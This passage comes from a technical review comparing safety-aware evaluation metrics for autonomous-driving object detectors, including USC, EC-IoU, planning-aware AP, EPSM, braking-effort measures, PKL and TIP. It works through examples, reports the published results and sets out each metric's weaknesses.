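Because SDE ignores the sign of the error, a box that is too near scores as badly as one that is too far away. Deng and colleagues count both errors because a box that protrudes into the ego vehicle's path can make the planner brake suddenly, and the car behind may then hit the ego vehicle.

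### Covering the object

A group at the car-parts maker Denso and the Technical University of Munich took the opposite view, that a box which is too near is usually the safer mistake. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, proposed "uncompromising spatial constraints" (USC), under which a predicted box should completely cover the real object as seen from the ego vehicle. The score has two parts. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) compares the boxes as they appear in a camera image:

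IoGT = area of overlap / area of the true box

A box could pass this test by being too far away but very large, so the average distance ratio (ADR) checks distance from above. It uses three points on each box: the nearest point and the leftmost and rightmost corners as seen from the ego vehicle. If g is the distance to one of these points on the true box and p the distance to its counterpart on the predicted box, then

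ADR = cube root of the product of g / max(p, g) over the three points

USC = IoGT × ADR

Each ratio is 1 if the predicted point is no farther away than the true one. Averaging USC over the matched boxes of each class, and then over classes, gives mAUSC. The overall score averages that with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

USC stops rising once a box covers the object, so it can't distinguish a good box from a bloated one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, therefore proposed a graded alternative, ego-centric IoU. It gives each point of the true box a weight,

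weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

so that the side facing the ego vehicle counts for more. Then

EC-IoU = weighted area of overlap / (weighted area of the true box + area of the predicted box outside it)

EC-IoU lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if the two boxes coincide. For distant objects, all the weights approach 1, so EC-IoU approaches ordinary IoU.

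The car in the earlier example is 4.5 metres long, with its rear bumper 15 metres ahead. If a predicted box of the right size is 1 metre too far away, it appears 15/16 as wide and as tall as it should (assuming a camera no higher than the car's roof), so IoGT is 0.88. The three distance ratios are also about 15/16, so ADR is 0.94 and USC is 0.82. If the box is 1 metre too near, it hides the real car completely, and IoGT and ADR both equal 1.

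| Measure | 1 m too near | 1 m too far |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Distance between centres | 1 m | 1 m |
| SDE | 1 m | 1 m |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| EC-IoU (α = 2) | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Only USC and EC-IoU agree with the earlier braking calculation, in which only the far box led to a collision.

USC gives high scores to oversized boxes. If the predicted box has the right position and length but is 5.4 metres wide instead of 1.8, USC is still 0.99, while EC-IoU falls to 0.34. On a car parked at the kerb, that box would extend 1.8 metres too far towards the traffic, and a planner might brake or swerve to avoid empty road. NDS includes a size error, but that makes up only a twentieth of NDS-USC. NDS-USC tracked collisions more closely than NDS did in the parking simulation, but the simulation measured only the collision rate and did not penalise needless braking.

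### Detectors that drop under USC

In 2026 Liao and colleagues scored camera, lidar and combined detectors on nuScenes. PGD, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, did well on mean average precision (mAP) and NDS but looked weaker on mAUSC. Earlier work by Liao and colleagues had found that, for objects within 10 metres, PGD had a lower mAUSC than FCOS3D, the older camera detector it extends, despite a higher mAP and NDS.

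NDS and NDS-USC can disagree enough to rank two detectors in opposite order. After further training with EC-IoU as part of the objective, the camera detector PETR had an NDS of 52.40 and PGD had 48.87. But PGD led on NDS-USC, 65.28 to 64.68, because its matched boxes covered the real objects better.

One possible explanation has little to do with safety. mAUSC averages over matched boxes only, so objects that a detector misses don't affect it. A detector that finds more of the difficult objects will probably place some of their boxes badly, which can lower its average. NDS-USC includes NDS, half of which is mAP, and this limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

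### Roadside lidar at an intersection

EC-IoU can also replace IoU as the test for a true positive. Suppose a car's box needs a score of at least 0.7 to count, and the box in the example is off by 75 centimetres instead of a metre. Its IoU is 0.71 whether it is too near or too far away, so it passes. Under EC-IoU, it passes if it is too near (0.74) but fails if it is too far away (0.68).

Liao and colleagues applied this test to TUMTraf, a dataset from an intersection near Munich where roadside cameras and lidar share their data with a vehicle. They scored only objects visible from the vehicle, first with IoU (ego-view mAP) and then with EC-IoU (EC-mAP).

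| Model | Ego-view mAP | EC-mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle only, lidar | 56.98 | 55.09 |
| Vehicle only, camera and lidar | 61.92 | 60.94 |
| Cooperative, lidar | 67.49 | 55.76 |
| Cooperative, camera and lidar | 71.11 | 68.44 |

Cooperative lidar scores higher than the vehicle's own camera and lidar on ego-view mAP (67.49 to 61.92) but lower on EC-mAP (55.76 to 60.94). Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to boxes that lie slightly too far from the vehicle. They didn't connect either model to a planner, so the reversal isn't evidence about crashes. The two models also use different sensors. When the sensors are the same, the cooperative model still scores higher on EC-mAP, though with lidar alone its lead shrinks from 10.5 points on ego-view mAP to 0.7 on EC-mAP.

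They did go on to estimate crashes, but they derived the estimate from the scores. They assumed that an intersection with some automated vehicles has 5.48 collisions a year, that EC-mAP and collisions have a correlation of −0.8, and that EC-mAP typically varies by 5 points and collisions by √5.48, or 2.34. Adding roadside sensors to the vehicle's camera and lidar raises EC-mAP by 7.5 points, so

reduction = 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.81 collisions a year

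which would cut the total by half. The −0.8 was guesswork informed by the parking simulation, which tested different scores and had no intersection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis rests on strong assumptions.

### A half-metre margin

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving software company TIER IV, uses a simpler rule. Planners usually leave a margin around obstacles, which the paper sets at 0.5 metres. Its planning-aware AP first discards objects hidden from the ego vehicle. It then compares the nearest surfaces of the predicted and true boxes, and rejects the match if the predicted surface is more than 0.5 metres too far away. For boxes that pass, the average distance between the four predicted corners and the true ones must also be within a threshold, which ranges from 0.5 to 2 metres. In the worked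 example, the box that is a metre too far away counts as a miss and a false positive, while the one that is a metre too near still matches at the looser thresholds.

Unlike most proposals of this kind, planning-aware AP was tested in closed-loop simulation. Tanaka and colleagues gave a planner the true positions of objects in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded drives, and then shifted some of the objects by 0.6 metres. The nuPlan score combines safety with other aspects of driving, and a higher score is better.

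| Shift | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, moved closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, moved farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For near objects, this is good evidence that the direction of the shift matters. Ordinary mAP is the same for both shifts, but the car drives clearly worse only when objects seem farther away than they are. Moving them closer improved the driving score slightly, which supports USC's leniency towards small errors of that kind but doesn't justify its leniency towards boxes three times too wide.

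Planning-aware mAP penalises errors on distant objects too heavily. Moving these objects farther away lowers the score to 25.0, about as much as for near objects, yet the driving score hardly changes. The size of the drop also depends on the shift being 0.6 metres, which is just over the limit. Under the same rule, a shift of 0.4 metres would have left planning-aware mAP at 100.

On real detectors, the metric reverses the order of BEVFusion and CenterPoint, a lidar detector. BEVFusion scores higher on mAP (68.4 to 56.3) but lower on planning-aware mAP (26.0 to 36.9). Safety scores from two groups now lower BEVFusion's standing, but both penalize boxes that are too far away, so the second result is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

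### Safety zones and injuries

None of the scores so far uses speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; method first presented at a 2020 conference) adds speed through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a 2017 model that turns rules of careful driving, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into minimum distances between vehicles. These distances depend on speed and differ for traffic ahead, oncoming traffic and traffic to the side.

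The metric works in three steps:

1. It predicts the movement of the ego vehicle and every real object for slightly longer than the ego vehicle needs to stop.
2. If an object comes closer than its RSS distance during that time and the detector has missed it, the miss is critical.
3. It estimates the speed of the possible impact and multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 if there would be almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 if someone would probably die.

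The frame's score before this step depends on the number of errors, the overlap of the boxes and the time the detector took to find each object.

Volk and colleagues illustrate the safety score with a scene from KITTI that contains nine objects. The detector finds five and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score is 0. Volk and colleagues created the collision course by raising the speeds in the recording.

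On a larger set of KITTI recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN scored higher than YOLOv3 on mAP (0.64 vs. 0.51) but slightly lower on safety (0.46 vs. 0.48). A third detector, RRC, scored highest on both.

With a factor of 0, a frame with one missed cyclist scores the same as a frame in which the detector found nothing. The other factors come from dividing the range into levels, not from injury data. The verbal ratings are also arbitrary. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", but *EPSM*, a later paper from the same laboratory, calls the same range "bad".

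EPSM replaces both the RSS zones and the fixed factors. Each object gets a weight equal to its criticality times the severity of a collision with it. Criticality depends mainly on time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the two paths meet:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This formula gives a criticality of 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles coming from behind. Any pedestrian within a few metres gets a criticality of 1.

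EPSM estimates severity with statistical models of real accidents. In the pedestrian model, a 40-year-old's risk of death is about 5% if the car is travelling at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h. EPSM therefore accounts for impact speed, unlike CARLA's collision penalties. When it combines the objects into one score, it counts the worst miss sixteen times and the second worst four times.

EPSM also scores lane detection and adjusts the total for combinations of errors. For example, missing a car in the next lane lowers the score only slightly if the system correctly detects the boundaries of its own lane.

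In one scene from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset of crashes, the detector misses a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The detector was a statistical model that the researchers could adjust to produce errors, so the scene shows how the metric behaves but doesn't show which real detectors are dangerous. The paper reports that performance and safety scores agree in most scenarios.

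EPSM's object score adds up the risks from real objects, so a phantom car doesn't lower it.

### Braking for phantoms and missed cars

The effort metrics of Kaul and colleagues cover both kinds of error, and they give results in physical units. The one for phantoms starts from the same braking formula as the earlier example of the stopped car. That formula sets the braking distance, v² / (2 × deceleration), equal to the gap left after the delay. For a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gap left is 22.6 metres, so the car must brake at 64 / (2 × 22.6), or 1.4 m/s². That is gentle for a single frame, so False Speed Reduction (FSR) also includes duration:

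FSR = time the phantom lasts × average braking it calls for

If the phantom kept its distance and apparent speed, it would take 1.8 seconds to pass the paper's 2.5 m/s threshold for a critical error. The 19-second phantom from nuScenes had an FSR of 7.2 m/s, or an average of only 0.37 m/s². It lasted so long because its position moved with the car.

The FSR formula treats each frame as if the car had not yet slowed down, so the result isn't a literal loss of speed. The worst phantom in the study had an FSR of 200 m/s, several times faster than any car in the dataset could have been going. A phantom that calls for maximum braking of 10 m/s² throughout a 20-second scene gets exactly that score.

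For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues use Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), the hardest braking the object would have required in any frame while the detector was missing it. If the object moves at a constant speed, the formula is the same as for a phantom. If it is speeding up or slowing down, they include its acceleration and solve the equations numerically. An MDR of 4 m/s² or more counts as critical.

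Steering may be easier than braking, so a third measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), estimates the sideways acceleration needed to avoid the object. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with half a metre to spare. If the missed car is directly ahead and the collision is 2 seconds away, the ego vehicle has 1.7 seconds to move over after the delay, which takes

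2 × 2.3 / 1.7² = 1.6 m/s²

In one nuScenes scene, a detector missed the car in front for 38 frames. MDR reached its maximum of 10 m/s², but LEA was only about 0.5, which corresponds to a gentle lane change. LEA doesn't account for whether the next lane is free.

FSR is mainly useful for comparing systems whose phantoms differ in number and in how long they last. Kaul and colleagues tested CenterPoint, BEVFusion and AB3DMOT, a tracker that works on another detector's boxes. These are the figures for cars, with each phantom counted once however many frames it lasted.

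| System | Phantoms, nuScenes | Total FSR (m/s) | Phantoms, Argoverse 2 | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 56,614 | 5,315 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 108,054 | 12,025 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 7,490 | 1,780 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produces 10% fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint but would cause 51% more needless braking, because its phantoms would cause more braking on average. Simply counting phantoms would therefore favour the wrong system. On Argoverse 2, however, AB3DMOT would cause less than half as much needless braking as CenterPoint, so a result from one dataset is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

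BEVFusion does best on phantoms in both datasets, but on nuScenes it misses the most cars and has the highest total MDR. This may be partly because the study used the same minimum confidence of 0.1 for all three detectors, and the same threshold can discard more detections from one detector than from another.

The share of errors that were harmless is probably higher than the 65% to 93% that fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The braking calculation ignores whether an object is in the way, so a separate check first decides whether a collision is possible. It draws an ellipse around each vehicle, covering where the vehicle could go under moderate acceleration, and looks for an overlap within five seconds. By then each ellipse reaches about 26 metres to either side, so the check can find a possible collision between two cars driving 50 metres apart on separate roads. It finds a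 collision possible for 98% of missed objects and 93% of phantoms.

As a result, about 90% of the missed cars that MDR rates as critical on nuScenes lie off the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and tests whether the two outlines touch. Across the three systems on nuScenes, it reduced critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it can fail to flag collisions caused by a later turn or lane change. That range is too wide to establish how many dangerous misses a detector makes. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding failures worth a closer look, not for certifying that a system is safe.

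## Scores based on how a planner responds

The braking metrics depend on simple guesses about where each vehicle will go. A planner-based metric uses a planner instead. The evaluator runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's boxes, and scores the detector by how much the two outputs differ. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score, however inaccurate the box is.

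### Planning KL-Divergence

Most work on these metrics starts from Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020. It has three steps:

1. Train a planner. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where a car will go next. Its input is a view from above with eight layers. Three mark pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks, and five mark the objects' positions at half-second intervals over the last two seconds. The training data were 1.2 million recorded paths, from every labelled car in the nuScenes training set.
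2. Produce heat maps. A grid of about 66,000 squares, each 30 centimetres across, covers the area from 17 metres behind the car to 60 metres ahead and 38.5 metres to either side. For every quarter of a second up to about four seconds ahead, the network gives each square a probability that the car will be in it.
3. Compare two sets of heat maps, one from the true objects (P) and one from the detector's boxes (Q).

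The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all squares x

PKL = Σ D(Pₜ‖Qₜ), summed over all future steps t

The divergence is zero when the two maps match. It grows when the detector's boxes lower the probability of squares the car would probably have entered given the true objects. The unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. A lower PKL is better, and there is no upper limit.

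The full definition compares how all the road users in a scene would move, and two assumptions reduce it to this sum. The first is that nobody receives new information during those four seconds, so road users cannot react to one another. Everyone except the ego vehicle then moves identically in both versions of the scene, and their terms cancel. The second is that the ego vehicle's position at each step is independent of its position at every other step, which isn't true of any real car. If an error turns a plan to drive on into a plan to stop, the positions differ in most of the roughly 16 steps, and PKL adds the difference each time even though only one decision has changed.

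The planner also has limited accuracy. Its most probable square was correct 19% of the time on the ego vehicle's recorded drives, and was 1.27 metres from the true position on average. Philion and colleagues argue only that the planner is good enough to rank detection errors sensibly.

### Deleting cars and adding phantoms

To test this, they deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance from the ego vehicle. The number of misses stayed about the same across trials, and only the distance changed. NDS hardly moved, while PKL was higher when the missing vehicles were nearer. When they chose the vehicles by speed instead, PKL was higher when the missing vehicles were faster, and NDS again stayed roughly flat. The network had learned from recorded driving that near and fast vehicles affect where a car goes, and nobody had programmed either pattern into PKL.

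Under general noise, such as random shifts in position, heading and size, PKL and NDS got worse together, though PKL penalised heading errors more.

Philion and colleagues also mapped where errors matter. They removed each object in turn and recomputed PKL, then did the same with a one-metre phantom object placed at each point of a grid around the car. Phantoms raised PKL most when they lay along the car's most likely path. The real objects whose removal raised PKL most were usually close to the car, but not always the closest.

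On real detections from MEGVII, a leading lidar detector at the time, the worst-scoring moment came when a false detection just ahead of the ego vehicle made a truck appear to be moving backwards, and the planner switched from driving on to stopping. In the best-scoring moment, the detector falsely detected several pedestrians, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues concede that a robotaxi has other reasons to detect people on the pavement accurately, and offer PKL as an addition to the usual scores.

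### The human study

Philion and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, which errors looked more dangerous. The workers compared pairs of two-second animations that showed the same scene with different errors. Each animation had small shifts in the objects' position, heading and size, a 5% chance of missing each object, and exactly one phantom per frame. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%.

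The researchers used only pairs on which PKL and NDS disagreed, so the result shows which metric people prefer when the two conflict, but not how often that happens. NDS is calculated over a whole dataset, so the researchers had to approximate it for short clips. Every animation had one phantom per frame, and NDS penalises a phantom about equally wherever it is, so the phantom's position probably decided many of the pairs.

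Some workers seem to have misunderstood the task. The survey called the car Herbie, and one comment was "Herbie runs into an object", which describes a crash rather than a detection error. This confusion could have favoured PKL, because someone who mistakes a phantom in Herbie's path for a real obstacle will call the scene dangerous, and PKL penalises phantoms there heavily. The study is decent evidence that PKL matches lay intuition about danger, but it does not show that PKL predicts crashes.

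### Every nuScenes submission, scored again

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues computed PKL for all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. The study was by the self-driving company Motional with Philion and Fidler. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was only 0.47 among the competitive methods, those with an mAP above 0.45.

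If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.93 means that the two metrics order one in nine pairs of detectors differently, and 0.47 means one in three. Guo and colleagues conclude that ranking by PKL would change the order of the top methods significantly. Some of the drop from 0.93 to 0.47 is expected when the comparison covers a narrower range of scores, since small differences are easier to reverse. The drop doesn't establish which order is the better guide to safety.

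Unlike mAP, PKL also requires the evaluator to decide which boxes to keep, because it takes a fixed set of boxes and ignores their confidence. Guo and colleagues used the confidence cut-off with the best F1-score for each class, which was also close to the best cut-off for PKL. They then varied the cut-off for cars. The median PKL for two lidar detectors, MEGVII (mAP 0.53) and Noah (mAP 0.65), was as follows.

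| Minimum confidence for cars | MEGVII | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 |

Noah scores better than MEGVII at its own best cut-off, but MEGVII would score better if both used a cut-off of 0.2. A PKL ranking of close competitors therefore depends partly on how well someone chose their cut-offs.

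PKL depends on the scene as well as the detector. At night, MEGVII's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, perhaps because there were fewer objects to plan around. PKL was 0.13 when the ego vehicle was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving at up to 2 m/s. So PKL can be used to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but an improvement in one detector's PKL between datasets may only mean that the driving was easier.

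Guo and colleagues reported medians to limit the influence of outliers. That is a strange choice for a safety metric, because the outliers are the frames in which the plan changed most. A detector could fail disastrously in one frame out of ten without affecting its median. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), a later paper that uses PKL to judge detectors, computes both the mean and the median.

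### The distance between two plans

PKL needs a planner that outputs probabilities, but many planners output a single path. If all the probability sits in one square, the divergence is infinite whether the plan moves by one square or a hundred. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL distances because they assume real randomness in the controller or the data.

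The simple alternative is to measure how far apart the two paths are. Schreier and colleagues define the average displacement error (ADE) as the mean distance between corresponding waypoints, and the final displacement error (FDE) as the distance between the last ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. The planner holds that speed when given the true objects, so the car would be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. When given the detector's boxes, the planner brakes at 5 m/s², and the car would be at 7.5, 10 and 10 metres. The gaps are 2.5, 10 and 20 metres, so ADE is 10.8 metres and FDE is 20 metres.

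The two approaches are closely related. If each waypoint is the centre of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the KL divergence at that step is the squared distance between the two waypoints divided by 2σ².

Researchers still use the displacement between plans as a score. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate driving video, runs one planner on generated and real versions of the same nuScenes scenes and averages the distance between the planned paths. For ranking detectors, though, Schreier and colleagues found that the displacement measures ADE and FDE correlated less closely with simulated collisions than average precision did.

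### A needless stop and a missed one

In the displacement example, the planner kept going when given the true objects but braked because of a perception error. ADE and FDE would be exactly the same if the two plans were swapped, so that the car should brake but keeps going. These scores therefore don't distinguish an error that wastes a few seconds from one that may kill someone.

PKL has the same problem. Take a planner with only two actions:

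| | Given the true objects | Given the detector's boxes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stop | go 0.9, stop 0.1 | go 0.2, stop 0.8 | 1.15 nats |
| Missed need to stop | go 0.1, stop 0.9 | go 0.8, stop 0.2 | 1.15 nats |

In both rows the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8). The formula includes probabilities but not the severity of outcomes, so a delay and a collision can get the same score. Swapping P and Q usually changes the KL divergence, but this asymmetry is unrelated to danger.

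The nuScenes re-scoring includes a hint that this matters outside toy examples. Deleting every detection gave a mean PKL of about 55, while adding five phantom cars in a circle 3 metres from the ego vehicle gave 199. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. Still, the phantom cars gave the higher PKL even though a car surrounded by them would probably stand still, while a car with no detections would drive into anything in its path.

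*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), from the self-driving company QCraft, gives further cases in which the size of a change in plan doesn't match the harm it causes. A phantom traffic cone can send a car on a long but harmless detour, while another error can shift the path only slightly and make the car hit a real cone. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, an error that switches sides changes the path a lot but does no harm. If phantoms appear on both sides of the car, the best plan may still be to drive straight on, so a metric that compares plans detects no error.

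Needless braking can cause a crash too, but that doesn't make the two errors equally bad. Several proposals try to bring costs back in.

### Weighting errors by gradients

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, start with a cost function, a formula that scores possible paths and that many different planners could minimise. Theirs has six terms: distance from the lane centre, heading relative to the lane, distance to the goal, current closeness to other road users, expected closeness to them over the next three seconds, and the effort of steering and accelerating. They fitted the terms' weights to human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. Minimising the fitted function reproduced human paths fairly well: the largest error in each scene averaged 0.6 to 0.7 metres in each direction.

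The gradient of this cost with respect to an object's position is how steeply the cost changes as the object moves. Ivanovic and Pavone use its size as a weight:

planning-informed error = average over objects of f(gradient) × ordinary error

In their demonstration, a simulated vehicle must avoid a head-on collision. Two predictions of the other vehicle's path have the same ADE and FDE, but the gradient is 0.90 for the one that veers into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veers away, compared with 0.57 for the true path. Here f is 1 plus any excess of the prediction's gradient over the true gradient, so the prediction that veers in gets a weight of 1.33 and the other gets 1.

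That seems backwards for preventing crashes. A vehicle acting on the prediction that veers in would keep well clear, while one acting on the other prediction would underestimate a real threat, yet that error gets no extra weight. The size of the gradient measures how much an object matters to the plan, but not whether the error makes the plan too cautious or not cautious enough.

The method can also make average precision stricter. Ivanovic and Pavone divide the nuScenes matching distance by 1 plus the gradient, so with a gradient of 1, a 2-metre allowance becomes 1 metre. MEGVII's AP for cars fell under this rule, so some of its errors were on objects that affect planning. The rule can never raise a score. They tried it on only one detector, so it is unknown whether it would change a ranking.

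Li and Yang object that a gradient describes only small errors. Suppose the penalty for being near an object is 1/d, where d is the distance.

| True distance | Detected distance | Gradient × error | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient method rates the second error as worse, but the first changes the cost more. The approximation is even less accurate when the detector misses an object altogether, because a miss isn't a small shift.

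### Changes in what the planner prefers

Li and Yang's own metric, TIP (after their title), uses the whole cost function. It applies to planners that give each action a utility, a number that is higher for better results, and choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(q, a) = the average utility of action a over the possible states of the world, given perception output q

Let p be the truth, a\* the best action given the truth, and a any alternative. The planner's preference for a\* is the difference

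ξ(q) = EU(q, a\*) − EU(q, a)

and the metric is the largest drop in this preference that the perception error causes:

TIP = the minimum over all a of [ ξ(q) − ξ(p) ]

TIP is zero if the error does no harm to the preference for a\*, and negative otherwise.

Li and Yang illustrate this with a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 metre to the left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past 0. Driving on is better than braking by 5 given the cone's true position, but worse by 5 given the detected one. The preference for driving on therefore drops by 10, and TIP is −10. If the detector had placed the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right, its error would have been larger in metres, but the preference would still be 5 and TIP would be zero. Li and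 Yang call the part of an error that changes the preference planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

TIP handles several of the earlier cases. Switching sides around an obstacle has little effect on it if both sides are about equally good. Phantoms on both sides of the car lower TIP even if the path stays the same, because driving between two obstacles has a lower utility than driving on an open road. In one real scene, a phantom vehicle made QCraft's planner brake so abruptly that the deceleration changed at 76.4 m/s³, while a typical limit for comfort is about 1 m/s³. The car was already slow and braking gently, so its path barely changed and PKL was only 0.8, but TIP was −115, a very bad score.

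But TIP does not distinguish between stopping needlessly and failing to stop when necessary. Suppose the penalty is 100 for hitting an obstacle, 5 for stopping and 0 for driving on a clear road.

| | Best action | True preference for it | Preference given the error | TIP | Cost of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle | go | 5 | −95 | −100 | 5 |
| Missed obstacle | stop | 95 | −5 | −100 | 95 |

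With two actions and two possible states of the world, the result is the same for any numbers, because swapping the truth with the perception output, and the right action with the wrong one, leaves the formula unchanged. TIP accounts for the stakes, so a phantom pedestrian counts for more than a phantom plastic bag. The last column shows the loss the car actually suffers, which is a different quantity, closer to what later work calls decision value.

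The empirical results are mixed in an interesting way. Li and Yang scored three lidar detectors on their own road recordings. (They negate PKL, so higher is better throughout.)

| Detector | NDS | Deng and colleagues' distance-weighted score | PKL | TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar network | 0.730 | 0.843 | −8.1 | −10.5 |
| PillarNeXt, one frame | 0.693 | 0.852 | −9.2 | −11.7 |
| PillarNeXt, five frames | 0.744 | 0.878 | −7.9 | −9.1 |

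NDS, PKL and TIP rank these three models in the same order, so using a planner added nothing to the NDS ranking. The distance-weighted score, which doesn't account for the one-frame detector's poor speed estimates, ranks them differently.

The best point to stop training depended on whether models were scored by NDS or by the planner-based metrics. Over 15 passes through the training data, NDS tended to keep rising. PKL and TIP barely improved after the seventh pass, and on each metric some models from the middle of training scored better than the last one.

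Li and Yang also repeated the human study with real detection errors and ten drivers, who compared 258 pairs of scenarios. The drivers agreed with TIP rather than NDS 82% of the time, rather than the distance-weighted score 66% of the time, and rather than PKL 61% of the time. As before, the study used only pairs on which metrics disagreed, and the drivers judged severity by eye.

### Estimating risk while driving

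A method designed for use on the road does treat the two kinds of error differently. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as an alarm for perception failures that threaten the current plan. There are no labels on the road, so the method needs a substitute for the truth. For example, if the radar detects an obstacle that the camera has missed, a separate monitor can infer that the camera is probably wrong and construct a plausible alternative scene that includes the obstacle.

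The method then predicts many possible futures for both scenes, keeping the ego vehicle's plan fixed, and computes a cost for each, such as one that rises as time to collision falls. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the plausible one, then

relative scenario risk = probability that B > θ, given that A ≤ θ

The threshold θ is calculated from the perceived scene. In the best setting, it is the 99th percentile of that scene's costs. The alarm sounds when a statistical lower bound on the relative risk exceeds 0.9.

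If the camera misses a car in the ego vehicle's path, most costs in the plausible scene will exceed the threshold, and the method raises an alarm. If the camera instead reports an obstacle that isn't there, the plausible scene is safer than the reported one, so there is no alarm. The method can therefore tell a missed obstacle from a false one, but only because it treats needless braking as carrying no risk.

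Antonante and colleagues built 100 scenarios in nuPlan with perception failures such as missed obstacles, phantom obstacles, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. The ego vehicle crashed in 24 of them. The alarm warned of 22 of the crashes and raised five false alarms, for an F1-score of 0.86. The warnings came a mean of 4.7 seconds and a median of 3.0 seconds before the collision. Two other methods, one based on worst-case movements and one on collision probability, detected about as many crashes but raised so many false alarms that their best F1-scores were 0.39 and 0.43.

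The test was easier than real driving in an important way, because the researchers made the plausible scenes by adding a little noise to the true ones, about 20 centimetres in position. They left the monitor that would have to construct these scenes on a real car for future work. The experiment therefore shows that the method can judge which known failures matter, but noticing a failure may well be harder.

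### Whose planner?

Each of these methods inherits the faults of the planner or cost function behind it. If a planner ignores cyclists, its plan doesn't change when the perception system misses one, so a planner-based metric scores the miss as harmless.

PKL's planner has gaps of this kind. Its eight input layers mark where objects are but not their type, so the PKL score doesn't change if a detector labels a pedestrian as a traffic cone of the same width and length. The input also lacks a route. Guo and colleagues point out that the planner may therefore lack the information to choose between turning left and right at a junction, and they suggest adding navigation goals.

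Changing the planner can change which errors matter. When Li and Yang computed TIP with PKL's neural planner, some missed vehicles behind the car affected the score because that planner sometimes reverses. With QCraft's planner, which doesn't reverse, missed vehicles behind the car had no effect.

A planner's driving style can also affect the score. Li and Yang removed a stationary vehicle from the detections of a car travelling at 14 m/s. With a planner that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the car needs about 30 metres to stop. TIP rated a miss at 30 metres as the worst, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the vehicle even if it had detected it. PKL and the distance-weighted score rated nearer misses as worse. TIP's ratings are more discerning if all that matters is whether a collision happens. But braking from 20 metres away would still have cut the impact speed from 14 to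 about 9 m/s, which would matter to passengers.

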